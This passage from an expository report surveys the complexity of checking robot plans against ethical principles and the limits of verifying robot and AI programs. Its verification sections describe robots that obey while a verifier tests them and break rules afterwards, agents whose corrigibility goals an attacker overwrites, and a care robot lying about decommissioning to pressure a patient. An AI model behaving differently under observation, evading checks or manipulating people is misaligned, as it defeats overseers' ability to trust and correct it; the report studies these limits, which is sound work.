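The full plan always ends with the patient in pain. The only way to avoid this is to skip the antidote and choose the medicines so that every check succeeds. Such a choice exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the plan is impermissible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (In the printed proof, the third action causes the harm instead of removing it, which must be a slip.)

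With ten medicines and eight checks, the plan has 20 actions, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of actions to skip. Simulating them all takes at most about 21 million steps, which is easy for a computer. Because skipping a check never helps, a better algorithm would try only the 1,024 combinations of medicines. With either method, each extra medicine doubles the work.

The decision is hard to compute because the actions interact. If skipping an action always had the same effect on the patient, whatever else the robot did, the controller could test the 20 actions one at a time.

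Many plans can be judged without the search. If the final state contains no harm, the plan is permissible. If it contains a harm that would not have occurred if the robot had done nothing, the plan is impermissible, and a single simulation can show this. The controller has to try the other subsets only when every harm in the final state would also have occurred if the robot had done nothing.

### Harm as a means

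The do-no-instrumental-harm principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal. A harm counts as a means if the plan achieves the goal, but deleting the harm from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make it fail to do so. In the footbridge case, if pushing the man did not leave him dead on the track, he would still be on the bridge and the trolley would kill the five, so his death is a means. In the switch case, the five would survive even without the one man's death, so his death is a side effect.

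In a workshop version of the paper, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) explain why the definition needs such counterfactuals by criticizing the definition in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formalization of double effect. That definition counts one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so Bob's wanting tea would count as a means to Alice's having it. The counterfactual test avoids this mistake because Alice gets her tea whether or not Bob wants any.

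The same effect can occur several times in a plan, so the test has to consider subsets again. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room stays bright unless the test deletes both effects. If it presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses changes nothing, but deleting one changes whether the light is on at the end. The search therefore resembles the one for do-no-harm, and Lindner and colleagues use a variant of the same reduction to prove that this test is coNP-complete. The double-effect principle is coNP-complete too, because it includes this test and its other four conditions are easy to check.

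A plan can satisfy the do-no-harm principle and still use harm as a means, as Lindner and colleagues show with an example. An outside event causes a harm whatever the agent does, so the plan does not violate the principle. The agent's action also causes this harm, together with a second fact, and the event achieves the goal only if both or neither are present. The goal is still achieved if the agent skips the whole action, but not if only the harm is deleted from the action's effects, so the harm counts as a means.

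### Comparing a plan with every alternative

Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle require comparing a plan with everything else the robot could have done, so the controller has to solve classical planning problems. For the Asimovian principle, it checks, for each harm in the final state, whether any plan leads to a state without that harm.

Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. It is hard because the shortest solution can be extremely long. For example, a cabinet might have 20 latches, where closing a latch requires all the latches before it to be closed and then opens them again. The latches go through the binary numbers in order, so closing all 20 takes 1,048,575 moves. The do-no-harm principle is in coNP because a shortened version of a plan can prove the plan impermissible, and that proof is never longer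 than the plan. Here, the proof may require an alternative plan that is too long to write down.

An algorithm can still solve the problem in polynomial memory by looking for midpoints between states, and the hardness proof is similar to the one for balanced rewriting systems.

Lindner and colleagues turn any planning problem into a question about whether a plan is permissible for a utilitarian agent. They add two facts worth 1 each and give everything else value 0. The agent can bring about the first fact at any time, but the second only after reaching the goal of the original problem. A plan that brings about only the first fact has value 1. It is permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution, because a solution would allow a plan with value 2. For the Asimovian principle, they give the absence of the goal a value of −1. If the goal does not hold at the start, doing nothing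 is permissible exactly when no plan reaches it.

Every plan that the Asimovian principle permits also satisfies do-no-harm, since a shortened plan is one of the alternatives. Checking the stricter Asimovian principle is harder because it requires considering many more alternatives.

A designer could reduce the complexity by comparing a plan only with alternatives that are no longer than it. A better alternative would then be a short proof that the plan is impermissible, and both problems would be in coNP. However, under this limit a robot whose plan is to do nothing would never be at fault for failing to rescue anyone. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) similarly distinguishes the set of all plans from the set of plans up to a given length.

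### Searching for harmless plans

A robot usually has to find a permissible plan, not just judge one. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) built the do-no-harm principle into Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. Benninger tested it on problems from a version of Sokoban, a computer game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. This version adds a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and trains, which crash if a crate is on the track at certain times.

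The table compares ordinary search, which ignores harm, with a version that checks each finished plan for avoidable harm and continues searching if it finds any. Benninger ran each search twice, once with a heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal and once without, and the table shows the slower time.

| Problem | Actions, ordinary plan | Actions, permissible plan | Time, ordinary search | Time with harm check |
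|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 seconds | 0.010 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 seconds | 0.040 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 seconds | 0.629 seconds |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 seconds | 851 seconds |

Problem 4 is the same as problem 3 except for a train crash at the start that nobody can prevent. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so checking it is easy. In problem 4, every plan ends with a harm that would also have occurred without the player, so the program has to examine all 4,194,304 shortened versions of the 22-action plan before accepting the plan. It had rejected thousands of harmful plans much faster, because comparing them with doing nothing was enough. Problem 2 also has an unavoidable crash, but its nine-action plan has only 512 shortened versions.

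Benninger also tried to steer the search away from avoidable harm at every step. All three versions failed to solve problem 4 within an hour because they ran the slow test on unfinished plans too. A cruder method, which counted all harms whether or not the player had caused them, took at most 775 seconds. These are four small puzzles, but they confirm that the theoretical worst case can arise in quite an ordinary situation, where something bad has happened that the agent did not cause.

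*Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a system that also uses Fast Downward but avoids the search through shortened plans. A language model drafts ethical rules for a planning problem, a person edits them, and the system translates them into action costs. The system then shows the user the resulting plan next to one made without the rules. The planner has to solve a classical planning problem, so the worst case remains PSPACE-hard, but planners like Fast Downward are built for such problems.

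### How the modelling affects the verdict

Skipping an action in the do-no-harm test may make later actions impossible. Lindner and colleagues skip those too and continue with the rest of the plan, so the verdict can depend on how the modeller words the actions. In one of Benninger's examples, a crate is on the track and a train is due. The player plans to move right twice and then push a different crate up. If the player skipped only the first move, the push would clear the track. But Fast Downward's version of the second move is "go from square 2 to square 3", which is impossible for a player still on square 1. The program therefore skips that move too, does not detect that the crash was avoidable, and permits the plan. Rewording the action as "move right" corrects the verdict, but Fast Downward then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07 to translate the problem.

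The footbridge verdict also depends on the choice of variables. "Dead on the track" combines the man's position with his death. If the model had a separate variable for each, one could delete his death and leave his body on the track, where it would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit pushing him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The double-effect principle would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller gave pushing a negative value.

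Under every principle except deontology, harm counts only if it is present in the final state. A robot may therefore hurt a patient as long as the patient has recovered by the end. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that record a harm permanently. Benninger suggests forbidding temporary avoidable harm. This would also speed up the search, because the program could discard a harmful partial plan at once.

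Deontology is easy to check because the modeller has already done the moral reasoning. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues describe a care robot that wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. Their system's explanation is that the second plan is impermissible "because lying to Frank is bad", which only repeats the value that the modeller assigned. If the modeller had called the same action "motivating Frank" and given it the value 0, deontology would have permitted it. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses much the same planning model and also does not require the values of actions and facts to be consistent with each other.

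A fixed value for each action cannot express the hospital's consent rule either, because giving the drug is wrong only without consent. The modeller has to split the action into "give with consent" and "give without consent", or let its value depend on the state. The second option keeps the problem in P, since the controller can simulate the plan and look up each action's value along the way.

### Would richer duties change the ranking?

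The results seem to suggest that duties are easy to check and consequences are hard. Reynolds had earlier found that consequentialism and deontology need the same amount of computing time. The two results are compatible because the complexity depends on how one defines each theory, and above all on what the theory requires comparing a plan with. In this model, deontology requires no comparison, do-no-harm requires comparing the plan with parts of itself, and utilitarianism requires comparing it with every alternative.

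A less demanding consequentialism can be easy to check. The double-effect principle requires the final state to have a positive value, and checking this takes one simulation. A controller that required only a positive final value would be as fast as one that looked up the values of actions.

Duties can also be much harder to check than they are here. If the hospital's rules have exceptions and the controller uses defeasible deontic logic at each step, the whole check still takes polynomial time. If it uses the cautious reading of constrained input/output logic, however, checking even a single step is Π2p-complete. That version of deontology would be harder to check than do-no-harm, unless their complexity classes turn out to be equal. A duty to prevent any harm the robot could prevent amounts to the Asimovian principle, so checking it is PSPACE-complete.

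Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means is another duty that a controller cannot check from a list of actions alone. Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalized it in 2018. According to the abstract in Lindner's list, their version depends on how an action causally affects people, so a controller needs a causal model to apply it.

Duties to avoid responsibility also need counterfactuals. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) consider several agents who each follow a plan. Active responsibility corresponds to deliberative STIT, in which the agent's own actions guarantee the outcome. An agent is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.

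Neither definition covers a case where three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, because no single man guaranteed the result or could have prevented it. Parker and colleagues therefore add contributive responsibility, which an agent has if it belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have done so without that agent. Each of the three men has this responsibility because he and either of the others form such a group.

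Deciding whether an agent is passively responsible is NP-complete. For contributive responsibility, the problem is in Σ2p, since an algorithm can guess the group and then check that the group's actions were sufficient. Deciding before acting whether a plan might make the agent responsible is NP-complete for both kinds of responsibility, so checking that a plan carries no such risk is coNP-complete. A duty not to risk responsibility for harm is therefore about as hard to check as the do-no-harm principle.

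Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, use differences in computational demand as a starting point for understanding ethical theories. They describe moral problems by their breadth (how many beings count morally) and depth (how much inference it takes to evaluate their interactions). An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other. On this view, ethical theories are strategies, each efficient for certain demands, rather than competing accounts of moral truth. The results on plans only partly fit this view. Looking up the values of actions is efficient for a robot with little time, but somebody else has to do the inference that produces those values.

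### Ranked values that extend over time

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) replaces numerical values with formulas of linear temporal logic. Such a formula can state that something always holds, that it eventually happens, or that one thing immediately follows another, as in "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". The formulas are ranked in levels, and no number of lower-level formulas can outweigh a higher-level one. One plan is better than another if, at the highest level where they satisfy different formulas, it satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a formula at that level that the other violates, the plans are incomparable.

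In their example, a hospital robot is delivering blood and someone is in its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to be dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting called the degree of morality determines where these goals rank among the values:

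| Rank of the goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | ask | ask |
| Between the two values | horn | ask |
| Above both values | horn | horn |

The hospital could choose the middle setting for urgent deliveries. Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing the last one, which puts speed above safety.

Deciding which of two given plans is better takes polynomial time. The algorithm simulates both plans and checks every formula along the way, so even duties that extend over time are easy to check for a given plan. The robot can also easily explain why it rejected a suggested plan by naming the deciding value.

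Three other problems are PSPACE-complete:

- Is there a moral conflict, meaning that no plan satisfies all the values?
- Is a given set of values minimally reduced, so that some plan satisfies all of them but no plan would if the robot restored any of the values it had dropped?
- Is there a better plan than the given one, up to a given length?

The first problem is almost the same as classical planning. If we treat the goal of any planning problem as the robot's only value, there is a conflict exactly when no plan reaches that goal. The second problem resembles the search for maximal consistent subsets in input/output logic, but each consistency check is now a planning problem. A robot that cannot satisfy all its values may therefore have trouble discovering that it can't. Grandi and colleagues conclude that in practice a planner often cannot guarantee the best plan, and they call for faster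 algorithms that approximate it. Their language is also poorly suited to values that an agent can satisfy to different degrees.

### Other agents and uncertain outcomes

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends this approach to several agents who do not know each other's plans. An optimistic agent judges each of its plans by the best result that the others' actions could produce, and a pessimistic agent judges each by the worst. Both methods can fail to distinguish between plans. In one example, a childcare robot has toys to share between Adam and Beth. A pessimistic robot has no reason to prefer any plan, because in the worst case Adam blocks all its moves while Beth takes toys in violation of every value. In another, several agents want somebody to empty a bin. An optimistic agent has no reason to empty it, because in the best case another agent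 will.

Taking blame into account resolves both examples. An agent that leaves the bin full risks blame for something it could have prevented, and a robot that takes nobody's toys cannot be blamed for theft. However, deciding whether a plan risks passive or active blame and making the optimistic and pessimistic comparisons are all PSPACE-complete problems.

Parker and colleagues found that the same question about passive responsibility is only NP-complete. The difference seems to come from plan length. In their model, every agent's plan is as long as the plan being examined. In the model with blame, the other agents may continue for up to *k* steps, and *k* can be exponential in its number of digits. As with the Asimovian principle, a short time horizon makes the question easier.

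All these plans are fixed lists of actions. A strategy instead specifies what to do in response to each thing that might happen. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must keep a plant alive without knowing whether it will rain. If the robot never waters the plant and it dies in a drought, the robot has no excuse, because watering would have saved the plant and would have been at least as good in any weather. Finding a strategy that guarantees a result, or one that no other strategy improves on in this sense, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. As with EXPTIME-complete problems, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP.

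*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) adds probabilities for the outcomes of actions and allows the agent to be unsure which moral theory is right. Its examples combine a theory that maximizes expected value with one that absolutely forbids certain things. The best action can then depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The algorithm is therefore expected to need exponential time and memory, and the paper recommends it for small problems that call for closer ethical scrutiny.

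## Can a controller's own program be verified?

A hospital that buys a robot wants to verify the robot's whole program, not just check whether one plan is permissible. The best-known results about program verification are negative, and some writers have concluded from them that nobody can verify an ethical machine, or even that a machine cannot be moral.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

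Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there were such an algorithm, H.
2. Use H to write a program D, whose input is the text of a program. D runs H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D enters an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
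3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H has answered that it doesn't. If D runs forever, H has answered that it stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such algorithm.

If a program stops, running it long enough will show this, but it is hard to establish that a program will run forever.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

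To see why, suppose an algorithm could recognize the programs with some such property. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. For any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and then does whatever G does. If M stops on w, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If M never stops, the new program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. Running the algorithm on the new program would thus reveal whether M stops on w, which would solve the halting problem. If the looping program has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

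The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of having a description with at most 100 states, which is easy to check. A property of the text can also guarantee something about behaviour. For example, a program with no command that operates the drug pump will never give the drug.

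*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program whose safety is an open mathematical problem. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved by November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps reveal nothing wrong with it.

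Duties to act can be even harder to verify than prohibitions. If a program breaks a prohibition, running it long enough reveals the violation, although no procedure can confirm every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every violation either when the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, because an answer that never comes can't be told apart from a late one. The danger rule is a duty of this kind if it has no deadline. If the robot has to give the drug within five minutes, running the program long enough reveals any violation, as with a prohibition.

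### A trolley problem about software

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, bring the halting problem into machine ethics through four versions of the trolley problem. The first three have nothing to do with computation:

- A trolley is heading for a group of children, and the only other track has men working on it. Neither choice is simply right.
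- The trolley will roll safely onto an abandoned track unless a villainess flips the switch, and you can stop her only by shooting her. She is about to change her mind, so the shot would injure her for nothing, but you have no way of knowing that.
- She is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. The shot would again be pointless, and you don't know about the rust.

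People are no better off than robots in these cases. In the fourth case, workers repair the switch and fit it with an automatic control. The villainess, who claims to have reformed, wrote the control's software and hands over its source code. A robot must keep her in custody if any sequence of signals would make the software send a train onto a track closed for repairs. Otherwise, it must release her. The robot has all the information that determines which choice is right, but no algorithm chooses correctly for every program she might have written.

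This remains true even if she guarantees that the software always responds in time proportional to the length of its input. Take any program B and input y. The control software counts the n signals it has received and simulates B on y for n steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise it does nothing. Every response is quick, but a dangerous sequence of signals exists exactly when B stops on y.

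The theorem means that every robot will misjudge some program or never finish judging it. But for any single program, some robot gets the answer right, either one that always detains the engineer or one that always releases her. The situation in which Englert and colleagues say a robot "provably cannot decide" therefore has to be chosen for that particular robot.

The robot can also avoid one of the two kinds of error by trying every sequence of signals in turn. It will eventually find any sabotage, and its only failure will be to hold an innocent engineer forever. The railway could avoid that too by letting her go and installing only software that comes with a proof of safety. The problem is unsolvable only because the robot has to be right about every program. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about gatekeepers, which often don't have to classify every program. If a gatekeeper may turn away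 some safe programs, it can work from a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse.

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the troublesome programs might be rare, and that a "typical" program is hard even to define. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on some designed to defeat the checker. In these simulations, the obstacle came from deliberate design and was not typical of random programs.

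The fourth case is morally easy, since hardly anyone would dispute that a saboteur should be stopped and an innocent engineer released. It is hard because it depends on a factual question about somebody else's software. In the first case, people disagree about what to do, but a controller that always steers towards the smaller group could be simple enough to verify in an afternoon. Verification would show that the controller follows its rule, but not whether the rule is right. A moral dilemma is therefore no evidence that a controller is hard to verify. The theorem is relevant to verifying controllers only when one applies it to the robot's own program instead of the switch's, as Englert and colleagues also do.

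### Robots that always respond

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a robot's program, which must finish each cycle of sensing, planning and acting in a limited time. The program in the proof of Rice's theorem may run M forever before it does anything else, so it is not a valid robot program.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, solve this by running M a little at a time. Their robot at first follows a program that always obeys the rules, and in each cycle it also simulates 100 steps of M. If M stops, the robot switches to actions that break the rules. Every cycle ends on time, and the robot obeys the rules forever if and only if M never stops. The simulation may need more and more memory, so this theorem assumes the robot's memory can grow without limit.

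A year later, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a closer analogue of Rice's theorem. They describe a robot's behaviour as the set of endless streams of inputs and responses it can produce, and a robot has a property if all its streams do. Their conditions are:

- Each cycle takes at most a fixed number of instructions.
- A robot that is outwardly idle can run an internal process, and engineers can combine it with any other robot. The combined robot can idle until the process detects something and then start the other robot's behaviour, or begin with that behaviour and then go idle.
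- The robots can run any computation, or can leave it to a computer in the cloud.
- The property is non-trivial, so some robots have it and some don't.
- The property is "regular". Idling first never turns a bad stream into a good one, and if a stream of idling is bad, no finite period of activity beforehand makes up for it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot has the property. The proof encodes the halting problem in two cases, which the hospital's rules illustrate. An idle robot obeys the consent rule, so the first case uses a robot that idles while simulating M and starts breaking the rule if M stops. An idle robot breaks the danger rule, so the second case uses a robot that obeys the rule while simulating M and goes idle if M stops. In both cases, the robot breaks the rule exactly when M stops.

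Some ordinary rules are not regular. "Give no drugs in the first 100 cycles" is not, because idling for 100 cycles turns a violation into compliance. An algorithm can check this rule by trying every possible sequence of 100 inputs. "Give at least one dose eventually" is not regular either, but it is undecidable, since a robot could give the dose only after M stops. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat being ethical and being legal as clearly regular properties, but a real legal code may contain a rule like the first one. Their theorem would not strictly cover such a code, though a similar construction might.

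### Robots that consult their verifier

The 2021 paper's second theorem applies even to robots with limited memory. Suppose an observer has a tool that predicts, from the programs and current states of two robots, whether the message one is about to send the other will satisfy a rule. If the tool is small enough to run on a robot, an engineer can program a robot to run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

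The robot asks the tool what would happen if a robot with the recipient's program were the sender. When two copies of the robot meet, the sender is therefore asking about its own program. It then does the opposite of what the tool predicts, sending an improper message if the tool predicts a proper one and vice versa. The argument doesn't use the halting problem, and it applies to any deterministic tool, even one that isn't an algorithm.

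The theorem applies only if the robot can consult the verifier. For robots with limited memory, it does not rule out a verifier that is too large to run on the robot and that the robot cannot query. A hospital could run such a verifier on a bigger computer.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove a similar result for interactive verifiers. Such a verifier reads the robot's program, chooses inputs for the robot, watches its responses and gives a verdict after a finite time. A verifier that finds against a robot in one test must do so in every test. The robot can follow the verifier's progress. With the consent rule, it obeys throughout the test and afterwards breaks the rule only if the verdict was favourable, so either verdict is wrong. Keeping the verdict secret would block this trick, but a finite test would still not reveal what the robot does later.

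Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to keep robots from acting unethically. This goes too far. The results do rule out a governor that has to predict a robot's choice while the robot can still react to the prediction. But a controller that permits or blocks a finished proposal doesn't have to predict anything. It only answers a permission query, and the robot cannot change the proposal afterwards.

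### The argument that machines cannot be moral

Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem, about machines that learn their moral principles from data. In the main example, a military drone is flying to destroy enemy aircraft at a base when civilians gather near the target, perhaps as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If its computation never ends, it carries on and strikes without having decided to. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee that this will not happen. Passamonti concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

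The halting problem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but the drone runs only one, and it is often easy to prove that a particular program stops. The danger in the example also comes from the choice to let the strike go ahead unless the computation finishes. If a timer aborted the strike when no decision had come within two seconds, the drone would always either strike or abort on time. Whether aborting is the right default is a moral question that does not depend on the halting problem.

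Learned systems are also a poor example of programs that might never stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, whereas Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about people. Passamonti's essay also leaves open whether its argument applies to machines with explicit rules, the kind this report is about.

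*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a similar leap when it calls evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" undecidable. Only a family of questions can be undecidable, so the term doesn't apply to a single system. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, in any fixed formal framework, some safe systems can't be proved safe. That is a reason to build a system that can be.

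### Finite memory

A real robot has a fixed amount of memory, unlike a Turing machine, which has an endless tape. With m bits, the robot has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without any input, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such machines, as is whether a robot can ever reach a state in which it breaks a rule. Balanced actions similarly made plan compliance decidable by fixing the size of every state.

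The theorems still matter in practice because verification can require too much computation. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, whereas a machine with one megabit of memory, or only 125 kilobytes, has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 301,030 digits. They add that checking a computer requires a much larger computer, which would itself need to be checked by an even larger one.

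Memory is a smaller obstacle than time. The midpoint method used for PSPACE problems could check the 125-kilobyte machine with a few hundred gigabytes of memory, which a large server has, but the check would take hopelessly long, at least if the checker had to treat every bit as relevant. Suppose, however, that apart from the sensor readings, only 30 bits determine whether the pump runs and how those same bits change. The checker could then ignore the rest of the memory and examine about a billion states. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to machines with finite memory, but whether verifying one is feasible depends on how its program is built.

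### Writing a program together with its proof

A hospital's supplier has to verify only its own program, so it can write one that is easy to prove correct and discard any version that isn't. For example, the program might contain a single command that operates the pump, placed inside a test for recorded consent or danger. Anyone can then confirm from the text that the pump will operate only when that test passes, for every patient and for as long as the program runs. Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides such questions for every possible program, but it doesn't prevent a proof about one particular program.

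The same approach works for software from a supplier nobody trusts. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Such a proof may be hard to find, and some good programs will fail for lack of one. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of checkable rules that fits in n bits fails to approve some compliant program of about n bits. A hospital can accept this, since the supplier can usually rewrite the program.

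Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of components proven to have a property, using a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Their undecidability proof restates Rice's theorem, as they acknowledge, so their main contributions are this proposal and what they say about programs that always halt.

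They also describe a filter for unverified models. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. If the model and the judge both halt, the combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the model outputs. This filter is similar to a rule-based controller and has the same weaknesses. Conflicting rules may leave no acceptable output, and a judge that checks only one output at a time can miss an omitted report.

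As with Cedar's policies, a proof depends on the quality of the specification and the records behind it. Learned components are also hard to verify because a neural network has no line of text that corresponds to the consent rule. The filter avoids this problem by requiring a proof about the judge instead of the network, but someone then has to write the judge. The proof also no longer applies once anyone changes the program.

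### A bounded horizon

Such changes are the starting point for the verification results in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by people. Nayebi gives an agent five separate goals, with deference to people at the top and its ordinary task at the bottom, and weights them so that the safety goals take priority over the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in an idealized game with an off switch, and bounds the probability of failure when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly.

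But an attacker could overwrite those goals, so Nayebi asks whether anyone can verify an arbitrary agent after a hack. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that idles unless a given program halts, in which case it misbehaves.

Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps and calls the result a "decidable island". Nayebi claims that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero in this case. The question is decidable if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, because an algorithm can list all the runs. The claim about speed is much more doubtful. The algorithm in the proof simulates many runs, adds random noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. This can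 distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that usually do, but it can miss agents that misbehave rarely.

If a simulation fills in 30 open facts at random and the robot breaks a rule for only one of the billion or so combinations, a thousand runs would almost certainly miss it. Deciding whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero is coNP-hard, by the same reduction from 3-SAT used for permission queries with open facts. A fast randomized algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists expect. But if 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the simulated patients resemble real ones.

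Melo and colleagues make the problem decidable by requiring that a model always halts and that its inputs have a fixed length of L bits. An algorithm can then test all 2ᴸ inputs. A message of 100 eight-bit characters would require more than 10²⁴⁰ tests, so they suggest examining whole regions of inputs in which a network behaves linearly, rather than one input at a time.

They also state more generally that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable, but this does not hold if inputs can be of any length. For example, the switch software in the fourth trolley case always halts quickly, yet no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is safe.

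The halting question comes up again with agents, because they call a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps or a penalty that grows with running time. The counter is more reliable because it stops the program whatever the model computes, while the penalty works only if the system actually chooses the highest-scoring actions.

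Checking a program can still be slow when the check covers only a limited number of steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must take nearly T steps on some programs, so in the worst case it is little faster than running them. The check also covers only those T steps, so a robot that passes one for an eight-hour shift may still break a rule a minute after the shift ends.

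Checking a single cycle can nevertheless cover all future cycles if the check starts from the right set of states. The set must include every starting state and contain no violation, and one cycle from any state in the set must end in the set, whatever patients and staff do. If an engineer finds such a set, the robot will never break the rule. For the consent rule with an exception for danger, the set could consist of the states in which the pump is locked unless the record shows consent or danger. For a duty with a deadline, the state can include a timer.

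In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, each cycle runs code without loops, so if the robot has finite memory, a SAT solver can test whether any cycle leads out of the chosen set of states. Finding a suitable set is the hard part, but an engineer who designed the pump's lock will usually know which states it was meant to allow.

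## Rule checkers in robots and AI agents

Several research groups have built controllers that apply written norms, and have either verified them or measured how long they take to reach a decision. None of the systems described here encountered the worst cases of the complexity theorems. Their rule sets are short, and most of the systems consider only one action at a time. Their errors usually come from missing facts or from not predicting later consequences.

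### An aircraft that chooses the least serious violation

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a controller for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. If it has no suitable plan, or its current plan isn't working, the controller asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". Every concern has a rank, and the controller compares plans by the most serious concern each might violate. If two plans tie, it compares the next most serious, and so on.

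Suppose the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
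| Continue straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. The decision takes only a few comparisons because people have already ranked the concerns and the planner has worked out what each plan puts at risk.

Dennis and colleagues verified the controller in a different scenario, where another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The remaining plans are to turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. A model checker ran the actual program through every possible course of events, including the intruder appearing or disappearing at any point. This confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

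Checking each of the four properties took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states. At that pace, checking the roughly one billion states that 30 yes/no facts can describe would take at least 13 years. Dennis and colleagues leave open how well the method scales.

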